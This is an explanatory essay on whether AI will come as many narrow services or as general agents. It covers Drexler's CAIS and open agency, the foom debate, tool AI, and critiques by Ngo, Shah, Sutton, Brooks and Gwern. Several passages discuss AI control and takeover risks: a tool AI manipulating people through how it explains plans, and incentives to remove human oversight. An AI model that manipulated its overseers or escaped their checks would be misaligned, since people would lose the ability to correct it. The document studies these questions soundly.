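# Whether AI is delivered as many narrow services or as general systems

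## What it means for AI to come as services or as a general system

Artificial intelligence (AI) can come as many separate services, each limited to one kind of work, or as a general system that handles nearly any request. Forecasters have long disagreed about which will prevail. The answer affects how suddenly new abilities appear, who controls them and how they might fail. People debating it can easily misunderstand each other, because the same software can be narrow in one respect and general in another.

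An AI product can be a narrow service to its user and still run on a general system. For example, a traveller might use an app that only translates Portuguese into English. The small company that makes the app has no language model of its own, so it pays a large AI laboratory to use one. The app sends each sentence to the laboratory's computers with a fixed instruction to translate it, and the model returns the English. With a different instruction, the same model would draft a contract or find the bug in a program, and the laboratory sells its use to thousands of other companies for purposes like these. Many apps that seem independent may therefore rely on a single firm.

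### Three levels

One can judge breadth at the level of the model, the product or the supplier. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The product is what the customer uses, including its screens, fixed instructions and limits. The supplier is the organisation that trains the model and sells access to it. A translation app, for example, can be a narrow product that runs on a general model. The model's supplier serves many fields, and if only a handful of laboratories do the same, supply is also concentrated.

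A voice assistant can seem general to its owner because it sets alarms, plays music and answers questions, even though its maker built it from separate programs for speech recognition, search and music. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, was a highly specialised model, but it came from a laboratory with interests across most of AI. A claim such as "AI is becoming general" can therefore be tested only if it specifies whether it is about models, products or developers.

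General models and narrow products differ because of how developers make them. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *training*, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. For a large language model, the examples are text, and the basic task is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Because the text covers law, cooking, chemistry and many other subjects, the result is a *general model*, which can be used for many tasks that nobody listed in advance. Developers make a *specialist model* by training it on one field or task, or by heavily adapting an existing model to it.

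*Fine-tuning* is a further, usually much shorter round of training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. The app's maker might fine-tune its rented model on conversations in hotels and pharmacies. A little fine-tuning leaves most of the model's other abilities in place, while a lot can turn it into a specialist, so the difference between the two kinds of model is one of degree. A *tool call* is a request from the model for other software to do something. The model writes, in an agreed format, the name of a program and the input it needs, such as a dictionary and a rare word to look up. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is working from. *Orchestration* is the work of splitting a large task, sending the parts to models or tools, and combining the results, which a person or a program can do. A product with enough tool calls can combine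 a general model with dozens of very narrow programs.

### Breadth and agency

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do. It is separate from agency, which is whether the system pursues goals over time by planning and acting on its surroundings. Discussions of advanced AI often combine the two, but Eric Drexler (2018) distinguished them in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

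Drexler's example of a broad system that isn't an agent is a translation system with knowledge of every subject. Translating a chemistry book well requires knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well requires an understanding of human motives, so more knowledge of the world keeps improving the output. Yet the system is still a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and its job ends when it produces the translation. His example of a narrow agent is the self-driving car, which has to plan and make decisions in traffic, but only within a bounded task. Drexler admitted that nobody has a sharp definition of an agent. He was inclined to use the word for a system "best thought of as directed toward goals" that also does some planning and interacts with the world.

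That test leaves much to the observer's judgment, and it can give different answers for a model and for the product built around it. Suppose a developer writes a program that calls a text-to-text model, carries out the tool calls it writes, feeds back the results, and repeats this loop until a goal is met. The model is still the same function, but the product now plans and acts. Assessing whether AI is becoming more agentic therefore requires looking at the loop as well as the model.

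LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, following Drexler, defines an *AI service* as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Agents can meet this definition, as does a car that drives one passenger to one address. A *general-purpose agent*, by contrast, is a single system that plans and acts across many kinds of task in pursuit of a goal. In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that services could together cover every task, including the development of new services, and named this model *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS).

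### A measure of fragmentation

*Fragmentation* is the division of provision at one level among many separate models, products or suppliers. Economists have a standard way to put a number on its opposite, concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction of the whole. With four equal suppliers the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one supplier has 70% and three others have 10% each, it is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The number of suppliers is four in both markets, but squaring gives the large share far more weight. The reciprocal makes the result easier to picture: 1/0.25 is 4 and 1/0.52 is about 1.9, so the lopsided market is roughly as concentrated as one with two equal firms. (Competition authorities usually write the shares as percentages, which turns 0.25 into 2,500.)

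The index can have very different values at different levels of one market. Suppose twenty translation apps each have 5% of users. Fourteen of them run on models from one laboratory, seven on its older model and seven on its newer one. Three other laboratories each supply one model, which two apps use.

| Level | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Product | twenty at 5% | 0.05 |
| Model | two at 35%, three at 10% | 0.275 |
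| Supplier | one at 70%, three at 10% | 0.52 |

The market would look fragmented if measured by apps but concentrated if measured by laboratories. In real data, shares of spending may also differ from shares of use. The index doesn't measure how wide a range of tasks each product can do. Four equal suppliers of general models score 0.25, the same as four equal suppliers of software that only reads X-rays.

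### Could one system pull ahead?

The question of concentration came first. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outran the rest of the world, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says that by "fast" he means weeks or hours. In his closing statement, though, he allowed that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. The mechanism he proposed is a feedback loop in which, once an AI is good enough at designing AI, each improvement makes the next one easier and slow growth becomes very steep. He also thought that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter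 of deep insights, so a small team with the right insights could build such an AI alone. In a live debate in 2011 he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this scenario.

Hanson answered with a thought experiment about a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve those same tools, keeps the gains to itself, then suddenly expands to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart had the insights and planned to use his tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with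 Robin Hanson*, that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

One failed team is weak evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky preferred other precedents, above all the rise of human intelligence. But he and Hanson agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others. The gap widens where quality depends on a few crucial choices, or where past wins make the next one easier. It narrows where firms need inputs from each other, information leaks, or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, notably how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. They still disagreed about how much of intelligence comes from a few large ideas and how much from accumulated content.

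Yudkowsky also observed in 2011 that AI projects resembled species, each writing its own code and taking little from the rest. That description fits less well now, because a company that rents a model and fine-tunes it depends heavily on other people's work, which is the interdependence Hanson had in mind. This does not settle whether one of the laboratories that train the models could still get far ahead of the others. Even if Hanson were completely right, the result would not have to be a world of narrow services, because his argument is equally consistent with a dozen rival general systems.

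### Tool AI

Four years later, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool reports the calculation in a form the user can follow, including the action's likely effects and the other actions that score well.

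If programmers can separate a system's calculation from what follows, they can always have it report the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all modern software, and he expected, without great confidence, that it would also be possible in AI with fully general abilities. A general system that only reported its results would have no goals in the world, and so no motive to deceive anyone. It could also help people work out how to build a safe agent.

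Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argued that neither of the two steps is simple. No program can examine every possible action in an open-ended problem, so its shortcuts partly determine which plan it finds. Explaining the plan to people is even harder. A full account of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. One could require plans that people find understandable, but then the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the reader's beliefs, which makes manipulation possible again. This objection is weak for a route on a map, which a driver can check by looking at it. It is stronger for plans that are harder to verify, where a very capable tool would be most useful.

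His other objection was about what people will build. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval, which is often too slow or adds too little. Here Karnofsky's forecast looks weaker than his safety argument, because people could build systems that act on their own even if tools were safer. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made this case in full. Karnofsky had once guessed that the tool-agent distinction explained why so few AI experts seemed worried about the goals of advanced systems. In 2016, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he said he had changed his mind about this as he got to know the field.

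### Why forecasters care

How suddenly AI abilities arrive matters a great deal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that if they come gradually, there is time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments along, but competition among many actors shapes the outcome and nobody can steer it. Separate services would tend to make change gradual, because each needs its own development work. A shared general model tends to make change more sudden, even when every product built on it is narrow. In the invented market of twenty apps, an upgrade to the largest laboratory's newer model could improve seven of them overnight, along with any legal or medical products customers had built on that model.

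Model suppliers have more control over these abilities than product makers do, since a laboratory that can raise its prices or withdraw its model has power over every app that depends on it. The main worry about a general-purpose agent is that it will pursue a goal its makers did not intend, in every field where it can act, whereas Drexler argued that bounded services shift more of the concern to how people choose to use them. But narrow products that share a model can also share its faults, so an error in how that newer model handles drug names could reach travellers through seven apps at once.

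## The case for many services

In 2019 Drexler argued against a particular picture of advanced AI, in which the first machine to match people at every intellectual task would be a single agent that improves itself. AI with that breadth is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Drexler called the machine in this picture an *AGI agent*, meaning one autonomous system with fully general abilities that pursues goals in the world and rewrites its own program. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described much the same feedback loop that Yudkowsky later relied on in his debate with Hanson. Drexler accepted the feedback loop but denied that it requires an agent.

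### Improvement without a self-improving machine

He argues that if advances in AI let people gradually automate and speed up every human task, those advances will also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. Faster research will then bring further advances sooner. None of this requires a system that changes itself. One program might design better chips while another searches for better training methods, and developers could use each to improve the other.

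The argument depends mostly on its opening supposition, which Drexler thought anyone who takes advanced AI seriously already accepts. The supposition doesn't specify dates or which tasks will be automated first. His examples at the time were modest, such as programs that tuned the settings of a training run or searched for better designs for neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected deeper innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

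Drexler thought separate programs could do AI research because the jobs involved have little to do with each other. Someone who writes tests for models needs almost none of a chip designer's knowledge. Developers building an AGI agent to do the research would have to create the same abilities and then also fit them into one autonomous system, which seemed to him to add work without achieving anything more.

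A developer can train an AI program and then release a fixed version that works without learning anything more, whereas people learn on the job. Drexler compared such a program to an expert who can't form new long-term memories because of a drug, but who can still solve a hard problem brilliantly. New knowledge can come from a central development team, which pools the experience of every copy in use and sends out an upgrade. A machine that learned only from its own experience would struggle to compete, because if N copies do similar work, the pool grows N times as fast as one copy's experience, and the training cost per copy is 1/N of the total. With 1,000 copies, a problem that one copy would meet every 1,000 days turns up in the pool about once a day.

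The research process also supplies services to people who want new products. Drexler's list includes interpreting a customer's request, suggesting a design, checking unclear points with the customer, building and testing the system, and upgrading it after release. Together these form a service that builds new services, which lets the collection of services grow to cover tasks nobody planned for. Drexler used "general intelligence" to mean this ability to grow, which the collection has as a whole even if no single service does.

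### What Drexler concedes

In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". According to the report, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide something beyond CAIS has therefore either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. One service coordinates the others and gives the user one seamless interface, so from the outside the collection might look just like a helpful AGI agent.

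A list of impressive things that a general system can do can't count against CAIS, because comprehensive services can do them too, by definition. Only the theory's claims about how developers organise these abilities, at what cost, and in what order the abilities arrive can be tested against evidence.

Drexler also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and AGI agents. He described AGI as a possible branch off the path of automated research, and he thought people would probably take that branch "unless actively prevented", because advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build and many people want to build them. This is in tension with his claim that the incentives to build them are "remarkably small". He explained that economic and military competition reward results, which services can deliver, while people pursue AGI itself out of scientific curiosity and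 long-held ambition. Even if he is right, weak incentives offer little protection once AGI agents are easy to build, since a few enthusiasts would be enough. His case then reduces to a forecast that very capable services will arrive before AGI agents do.

The theory also depends less on small, scattered systems than its name suggests. Drexler described the systems as "differentiated (but not necessarily narrow)" and considered automated research compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. CAIS therefore implies division among products and, in its 2019 form, among models, but it implies nothing about suppliers, so one company could own every service.

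### Why the work would divide

Drexler's broadest argument for many services was that knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. A student can learn organic chemistry without financial management, so different people can learn them at the same time, and he expected machine training to divide similarly. Humans specialize partly because they have limited time to learn, and a computer could learn both subjects, but Drexler replied that merging them would still bring little benefit because a chemist's daily work rarely bears on an accountant's.

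He saw the same pattern in organisations, from Adam Smith's pin factory to the modern corporation. A chemical plant needs chemists, accountants and managers, and the managers' work overlaps only a little with that of the others. A single opaque system that ran the plant would have to reproduce this division internally, where nobody could inspect it. This is a good reason to expect a division of labour, but the division could be within one model rather than between separate models. Even if merging models brings little benefit, developers may do it if it has few drawbacks.

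In *end-to-end training*, developers train one network to go from raw input to final result, without building separate parts for the steps between. Drexler questioned what this could mean for a system that had to hold conversations, steer vehicles and do AI research. He asked what its inputs would be and what single score training would improve. Researchers at the time had difficulty getting skills to transfer even between similar video games, so he saw no reason to expect a compelling advantage from learning radically different tasks together. He preferred to share skills by sharing components. A program for theoretical physics could use a strong mathematics program instead of discovering the mathematics itself.

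This was his most vulnerable argument, because it relied on nobody having a good answer. Language models provided one for a large part of human work. Their input and output are both text, and they are scored on how well they predict the next word.

Testing gives developers a practical reason to keep parts separate. They can test a component with one job on that job alone, then reuse it in other products once it has proved reliable, although this leaves the handovers between components untested. They can also have independently built programs criticise each other's proposals. These advantages might lead developers to choose separate parts even where a single system performs slightly better, though probably not where it performs much better. Some readers objected that so many parts would be expensive to develop. Drexler thought they were imagining cutting up a finished general system, whereas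 developers usually start with components and combine them.

His most surprising evidence came from inside a single network. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small managing network, or gate, passes each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks, known as experts. In its basic form the output is

y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i makes of it, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives to that expert. Most of the weights are zero, and the computer skips those experts entirely. Developers can therefore add many more adjustable numbers to the model with little extra computation for each input. Noam Shazeer and colleagues used this method in a translation system in 2017 and increased the model's capacity about a thousandfold. The experts all started with the same design, and nobody assigned them subjects, but during training they came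 to specialise in particular points of grammar and meaning. Drexler expected the advantages of such specialisation to grow as tasks became broader.

The result supports his view that dividing the labour is efficient, but it is poor evidence for separate services. Developers train the gate and the experts together and release them as one model, and customers cannot buy the expert on some point of grammar separately. If a general model can get the benefits of specialisation internally, there is less need for a market of specialists.

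### Tiling task-space

A collection of services needs a way to match each request to the right one. Neural networks already represent things such as images, sentences and products as *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, and training gives similar things similar vectors. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services in the same way. Each service then covers a region of *task-space*, like a tile on a floor. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles represents tasks that no service can yet perform.

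A common measure of closeness between two vectors is their *cosine similarity*:

cos(r, s) = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₙsₙ) / (|r| × |s|)

Here r and s are the vectors for the request and the service, and |r| is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Random vectors with hundreds of entries almost always score close to 0, so a much higher score is a sign that the request and the service are related.

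In an invented example, each vector has four entries, which stand for text, images, medicine and sound. A real system would use far more entries, and few would have such a clear meaning. One patient's request to translate a hospital letter has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). Another patient's request to check a heartbeat recording for a murmur has the vector (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The medical translation service has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), so its similarity to the letter request is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

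| Service | Vector | Similarity to the letter request | Similarity to the heartbeat request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical translation | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| X-ray reading | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Photo captioning | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0 |

The letter goes to the medical translation service. The heartbeat has no good match, because the two medical services share its subject but neither handles sound. If the system requires a similarity of at least 0.7, no service qualifies, and the request goes to a slower service that builds the missing one. That service gathers heartbeat recordings labelled by cardiologists, trains a model on them, tests it and adds it to the collection. The first request might take weeks, but later ones would take seconds. If ordinary training failed, Drexler imagined a still slower layer of AI research systems that would look for new network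 designs and training methods.

Finding the nearest vector takes little computation, even in a huge collection. Drexler cited an algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. The Chinese company Alibaba used it to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. But shopping is an easy test, since a bad recommendation does the customer little harm. A medical request needs a service that will do the job well, so developers would have to train the vectors until closeness predicted performance. Drexler was more confident in tiling as a way to think about services than as an engineering plan.

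Even as a way of thinking, tiling the space of tasks with services is compatible with very general models, because a single service can cover any range of tasks. One model could handle nine-tenths of them, with a few specialists handling the rest. The component that matches requests to services also has to understand any request well enough to place it, which is itself a broad ability. Drexler concluded only that if matching works well, developers have less need to make each model as broad as possible.

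### Forecast and advice

Drexler meant CAIS as both a description of how AI is developed and a recommendation to developers. He observed that developers already make services that translate text, recognise faces or play Go, and that they increasingly use AI tools to do so. He argued that this pattern can continue up to and beyond human ability, and that developers should keep to it because it makes AI easier to control. He considered it fortunate that the recommendation matches the description, since people more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they already do.

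If general agents turned out to be cheaper and better than narrow services, however, the description would be wrong. The advice would then be more expensive to follow, but it might still be good. And if AGI agents are likely "unless actively prevented", developers can't rely on the trend alone to keep them on the recommended path.

Drexler's claim about the models themselves is the easiest to test. He wrote that current AI systems were obviously specialised and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". This fairly described most AI at the time, when separate networks recognised faces, classified images and played Go. It would stop being true of models if a single training run regularly produced a model that was good at many tasks its developers hadn't singled out. He also predicted diminishing returns from stretching one system across all of human knowledge, which researchers can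 check by comparing general models with specialised ones. His forecast that services will come before AGI agents is harder to test, because no clear line separates the two and people can disagree about whether an AGI agent has arrived.

### After large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. In 2023 Drexler revisited the report and called the advances since then "strange and rapid". He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment by another writer more than four years after the report, attributes the report's main problem to its neglect of foundation models, another name for general models. The report had left that writer picturing developers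 training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

Drexler kept the outline of his theory but gave up part of the argument for it. He thought the services model still described how people used AI, since developers adapt general models to particular jobs, which can make the models cheaper and more reliable. He had also argued that putting every ability into one system would make it more complicated to develop, but he now judged that language models had greatly weakened this argument, though not quite defeated it. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, and that people would probably build them.

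Other parts of the theory gained support. Language models learn from text without acting in the world, which fits his separation of learning from doing. Developers had also begun to use language models to produce training data for other language models, so AI was speeding up AI research without any system rewriting itself. He still expected the best general-purpose language products to combine several models, even for text-only work.

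The revised theory is more plausible than the original but harder to refute. In 2019 a single model with very broad abilities would have counted against Drexler's expectations, but by 2023 he could treat it as something to build services from. That is a reasonable response to new evidence. However, the theory is now mainly about products and how people organise them, so we can no longer test it by how broad the underlying model is.

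### Open agency

Drexler proposed the *open agency* model for organising such products. He contrasted it with a *unitary agent*, which makes its plans and carries them out inside one opaque process. He did not object to unitary agents for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as board games. He designed open agency for long projects that need many skills, such as developing a drug or building a factory.

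For the factory, people would first give the goal and budget to generative models, which would propose a range of plans. Other models would compare the plans and look for flaws, to help people choose one. Agents with limited tasks would then carry out the steps, each with its own schedule and budget, while separate systems monitored the results so that people could revise the plan. Drexler pointed out that people already use AI in roughly this way for smaller jobs like planning a trip, where the software suggests options and then makes the reservations.

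The largest change from 2019 is in a note on what open agency does not require, where Drexler wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. He made a similar point in a companion article on what he called role architectures, in which language models take on different roles within one system. So an open agency could divide its work among a planner, a critic and several agents and still run entirely on one laboratory's general model.

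That arrangement would lose some of the benefit Drexler wanted from diverse and independent critics, because a critic that runs on the same model as the planner may miss the same mistakes. Using models from different laboratories would probably help, which gives customers a reason to keep several suppliers.

Drexler also claimed that merging all the roles into one agent would be costly and would only seem to make things simpler, but he gave no measurements to support this. The claim is most convincing where different people are accountable for different decisions, as in a large building project. For a task that one person could finish in an afternoon, a single agent may well be simpler.

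### Back to specialists

Since 2024 Drexler has written about arms races, international cooperation and the structure of AI systems in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In June 2025 he returned to the subject of specialisation with *Orchestrating Intelligence*. He saw a shift towards systems in which some models direct more specialised ones, so that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

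His explanation was that knowledge has a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised domains, each with its own core and outer layers. This improves on the separate blocks of knowledge in the 2019 report because it explains why broad training helps with so many tasks: they all draw on the same core. If the core is compact, developers could give every specialist a copy at little cost and add only the domain it needs. But they could also put the core and all the domains into one large model, perhaps a mixture of experts. Their choice will depend on relative cost and performance, not only on the structure of knowledge.

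In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler continued to separate intelligence from agency. He described current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. The essay also notes that AI teams can quickly adopt each other's published designs and shared code, unlike biological evolution, in which bats could not borrow the wings that birds had evolved. This sharing supports Hanson's view that information leaks keep competitors close together, at least for the designs that laboratories choose to publish.

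By January 2026 Drexler had drawn together two years of this work, 27 articles in all, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He wrote there that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity", and that people can direct even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Someone could accept that this is possible and still expect many people to build such agents. Drexler himself expected this in 2019 and again in 2023.

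## The case for general systems, and the replies

Drexler's early critics accepted part of his forecast. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought that AI services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. In his 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also expected services to come first. Both doubted that services would stay ahead, because they expected a single system, once developers could build one, to do most tasks better than a collection of separate parts.

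### Combining weak services

Ngo's main objection is a dilemma. A powerful service is hard to make safe, but "the less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine them" into something that can compete with a single agent.

His example was the blog post he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from reading and conversation. As he wrote, he kept that impression in mind, revised it often and drew on much of his other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. The two would have to pass the whole changing impression back and forth, so there would be little point in keeping them separate.

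Ngo did not deny that a very capable AI might have distinct parts. But he thought it would be uncompetitive to insist that people specify, or even understand, what each part does, because nobody knows how the best cognitive structures work. Drexler's theory, however, requires each service to do a known job. Otherwise, Ngo pointed out, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service.

He also observed that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If hundreds of services all need memory, language and common sense, it is probably cheaper to build those once, in one system. However good the services are, something with a broad understanding of the world has to combine them for each new task.

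Drexler's side can answer that a service can have broad understanding, since a good translation service already needs it. The coordinator could also be made up of smaller services, as in Drexler's open agency model. Ngo anticipated this reply and said the real disagreement would then be about how well such a divided coordinator could compete.

He seems right that a collection of services needs at least one broad model, but that doesn't mean the broad model should do all the work. A general model could plan a research project in biology and still send a protein's sequence to a specialist program that predicts its shape, because the two programs need to exchange very little. Writing an essay about someone's ideas is much harder to divide. People may also overestimate how much breadth a hard task requires. Ngo observed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later exchange with Yudkowsky,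 that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

### Training the whole system together

Shah based his objection on the recent history of neural networks. In computer vision and language processing, and increasingly in robotics, end-to-end training had produced better results than combining separately designed stages. He expected a single general system to likewise outperform a collection of services.

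Separate stages lose information when one passes its output to the next. Suppose one program lists the objects in a photograph and another writes a caption from the list. The list "man, dog, stick" doesn't show whether the man is throwing the stick or the dog is bringing it back. End-to-end training adjusts both programs to improve the final caption, so the first learns to pass on the information the second needs.

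Drexler replied by email, and Shah published extracts in the comments under his summary. Drexler attributed the objection to "an illusion of simplicity". He argued that putting every ability into one opaque box hides the machinery that connects them, but that machinery still has to exist, and developers could also use it to connect services. In the caption example, the programs could exchange vectors instead of a list of words, and developers could train them together if they often worked as a pair.

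He also repeated his report's claims that end-to-end training has no clear meaning for a very broad system and that most subjects have few direct links with each other. He attributed the lack of links to the subjects themselves, not to the limits of human minds.

Shah answered that services become more opaque as developers connect them more closely. One commenter imagined a language model shared by a keyboard's autocorrection, a translator and several text classifiers, each of which sent its errors back to improve the model. Shah accepted that this could work but expected the model's internal vectors to become harder and harder to interpret. Under Drexler's reply, services therefore keep their performance but lose some of the separation that made them attractive. Shah also suspected that links between subjects seem sparse only because human brains are too small to handle large problems whole.

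Another commenter proposed an experiment that would connect the internal layers of a network that plays the video game *Mario* to those of one that translates Greek, then continue training. If the two tasks have nothing useful to share, the connections should end up with small weights. The success of language models doesn't quite show whether such different tasks help each other. One model may be good at both chemistry and Greek because both draw on the same grasp of language and reasoning, even if knowing chemistry does nothing for its Greek.

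Training one model on everything also creates a practical difficulty. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of methods for building networks from separable parts, points out that the learning signals from different tasks can interfere when developers fine-tune one model on all of them. A change that reduces the error on legal questions might increase it on medical ones. Developers can give each task its own small module, but they often attach those modules to a single large model, so interference is a stronger argument for specialised products than for separately trained models.

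Shah conceded in the email exchange that structured systems cope better with situations unlike those in their training data. Two years later he restated his view more carefully. He now thought that for any task, there is some level of data, model size and computing power above which an end-to-end system does better on the kind of cases it was trained on. Below that level, a system of joined parts usually does better. Harder tasks have a higher level, so as all three resources grow, end-to-end systems take over one task after another, while people use joined parts for new, harder tasks.

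This version explains why both kinds of system can thrive at once. But nobody can say in advance where the thresholds are, so a supporter can explain any success of joined parts by saying the threshold hasn't been reached yet. The version's one testable prediction is that, for a given task, developers will move from joined parts to a single system and seldom move back.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gave a reason to expect developers to keep crossing such thresholds. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. He argued that AI researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so far more computing power becomes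 available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and the methods that can use it then outperform the others. Sutton named two methods, search and learning, that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

He drew the lesson from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded in a similar way by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that used built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks trained on data replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers. In each field, built-in knowledge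 helped at first, but progress then stalled until researchers turned to search or learning instead.

But general methods can produce specialised systems. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess, and a speech recogniser only recognises speech. In all four of Sutton's examples, developers used general methods to build specialised systems, and Drexler's developers could use the same methods to train many more. Sutton's lesson counts against services only where people decide in advance how to divide a task and what information the parts should exchange. That is a problem for Drexler's theory, but Ngo had already identified it.

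The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that these systems still relied on human design, but in different places. The networks that label images have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and they would need vastly more computation to learn this. People also choose the design of the network and prepare its training data, and the resulting networks can still lack knowledge that any driver has. One network for automated driving read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and American speed limit signs are white.

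Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort and energy. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He complained that training was becoming too expensive for anyone but very large companies, and he didn't think AI research could continue that way.

Brooks's accounting is sensible, but it doesn't clearly favour specialists. If a training run is very expensive, its owner has a strong reason to use the resulting model for as many tasks as possible. High costs also reduce the number of suppliers. Large companies have since trained far bigger networks than the ones he complained about, and they sell access to them widely.

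The economist Brad DeLong accepts Sutton's history but doubts that its lesson covers every problem. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the lesson to hold, and what people should do about the rest. Sutton's own examples were favourable to the lesson. A game of Go ends with a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice, and speech researchers can collect recordings with transcripts. A factory with forty recorded cases of a rare fault can't produce more by buying computers. Knowledge built in by an engineer may be worth more there, although a general model might also need fewer examples than a specialist trained from nothing.

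### Agents and tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen, responds to Karnofsky's proposal that AI should report its calculations and leave the actions to people. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete such tools, both because they are worth more to their owners and because they learn better.

The first argument uses a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a person does part of a process, speeding up the machine's part can never bring the total time below what the person takes. In Gwern's example, human checks account for half the delay in a trading system, so better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. Suppose a program spends nine minutes preparing a decision and a person spends one minute approving it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better program needs only six seconds,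 removing the person saves about 91%, because the same one-minute check now takes up most of the total.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern's essay, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

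How much human oversight slows an AI project depends on how often a person has to step in. Peter McCluskey's review *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) considers a project to cure cancer in which people check each smaller goal before the AI pursues it. McCluskey thought the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months. He had not found a realistic case where such a delay created a strong incentive to use a general agent, but he found this one close enough "to be unsettling". A person who approves only the largest decisions would add little delay. That person would resemble a company's board more than its chief executive, and Ngo expected companies to drop the chief executive once one AI gave better strategic advice and another carried it out just as well.

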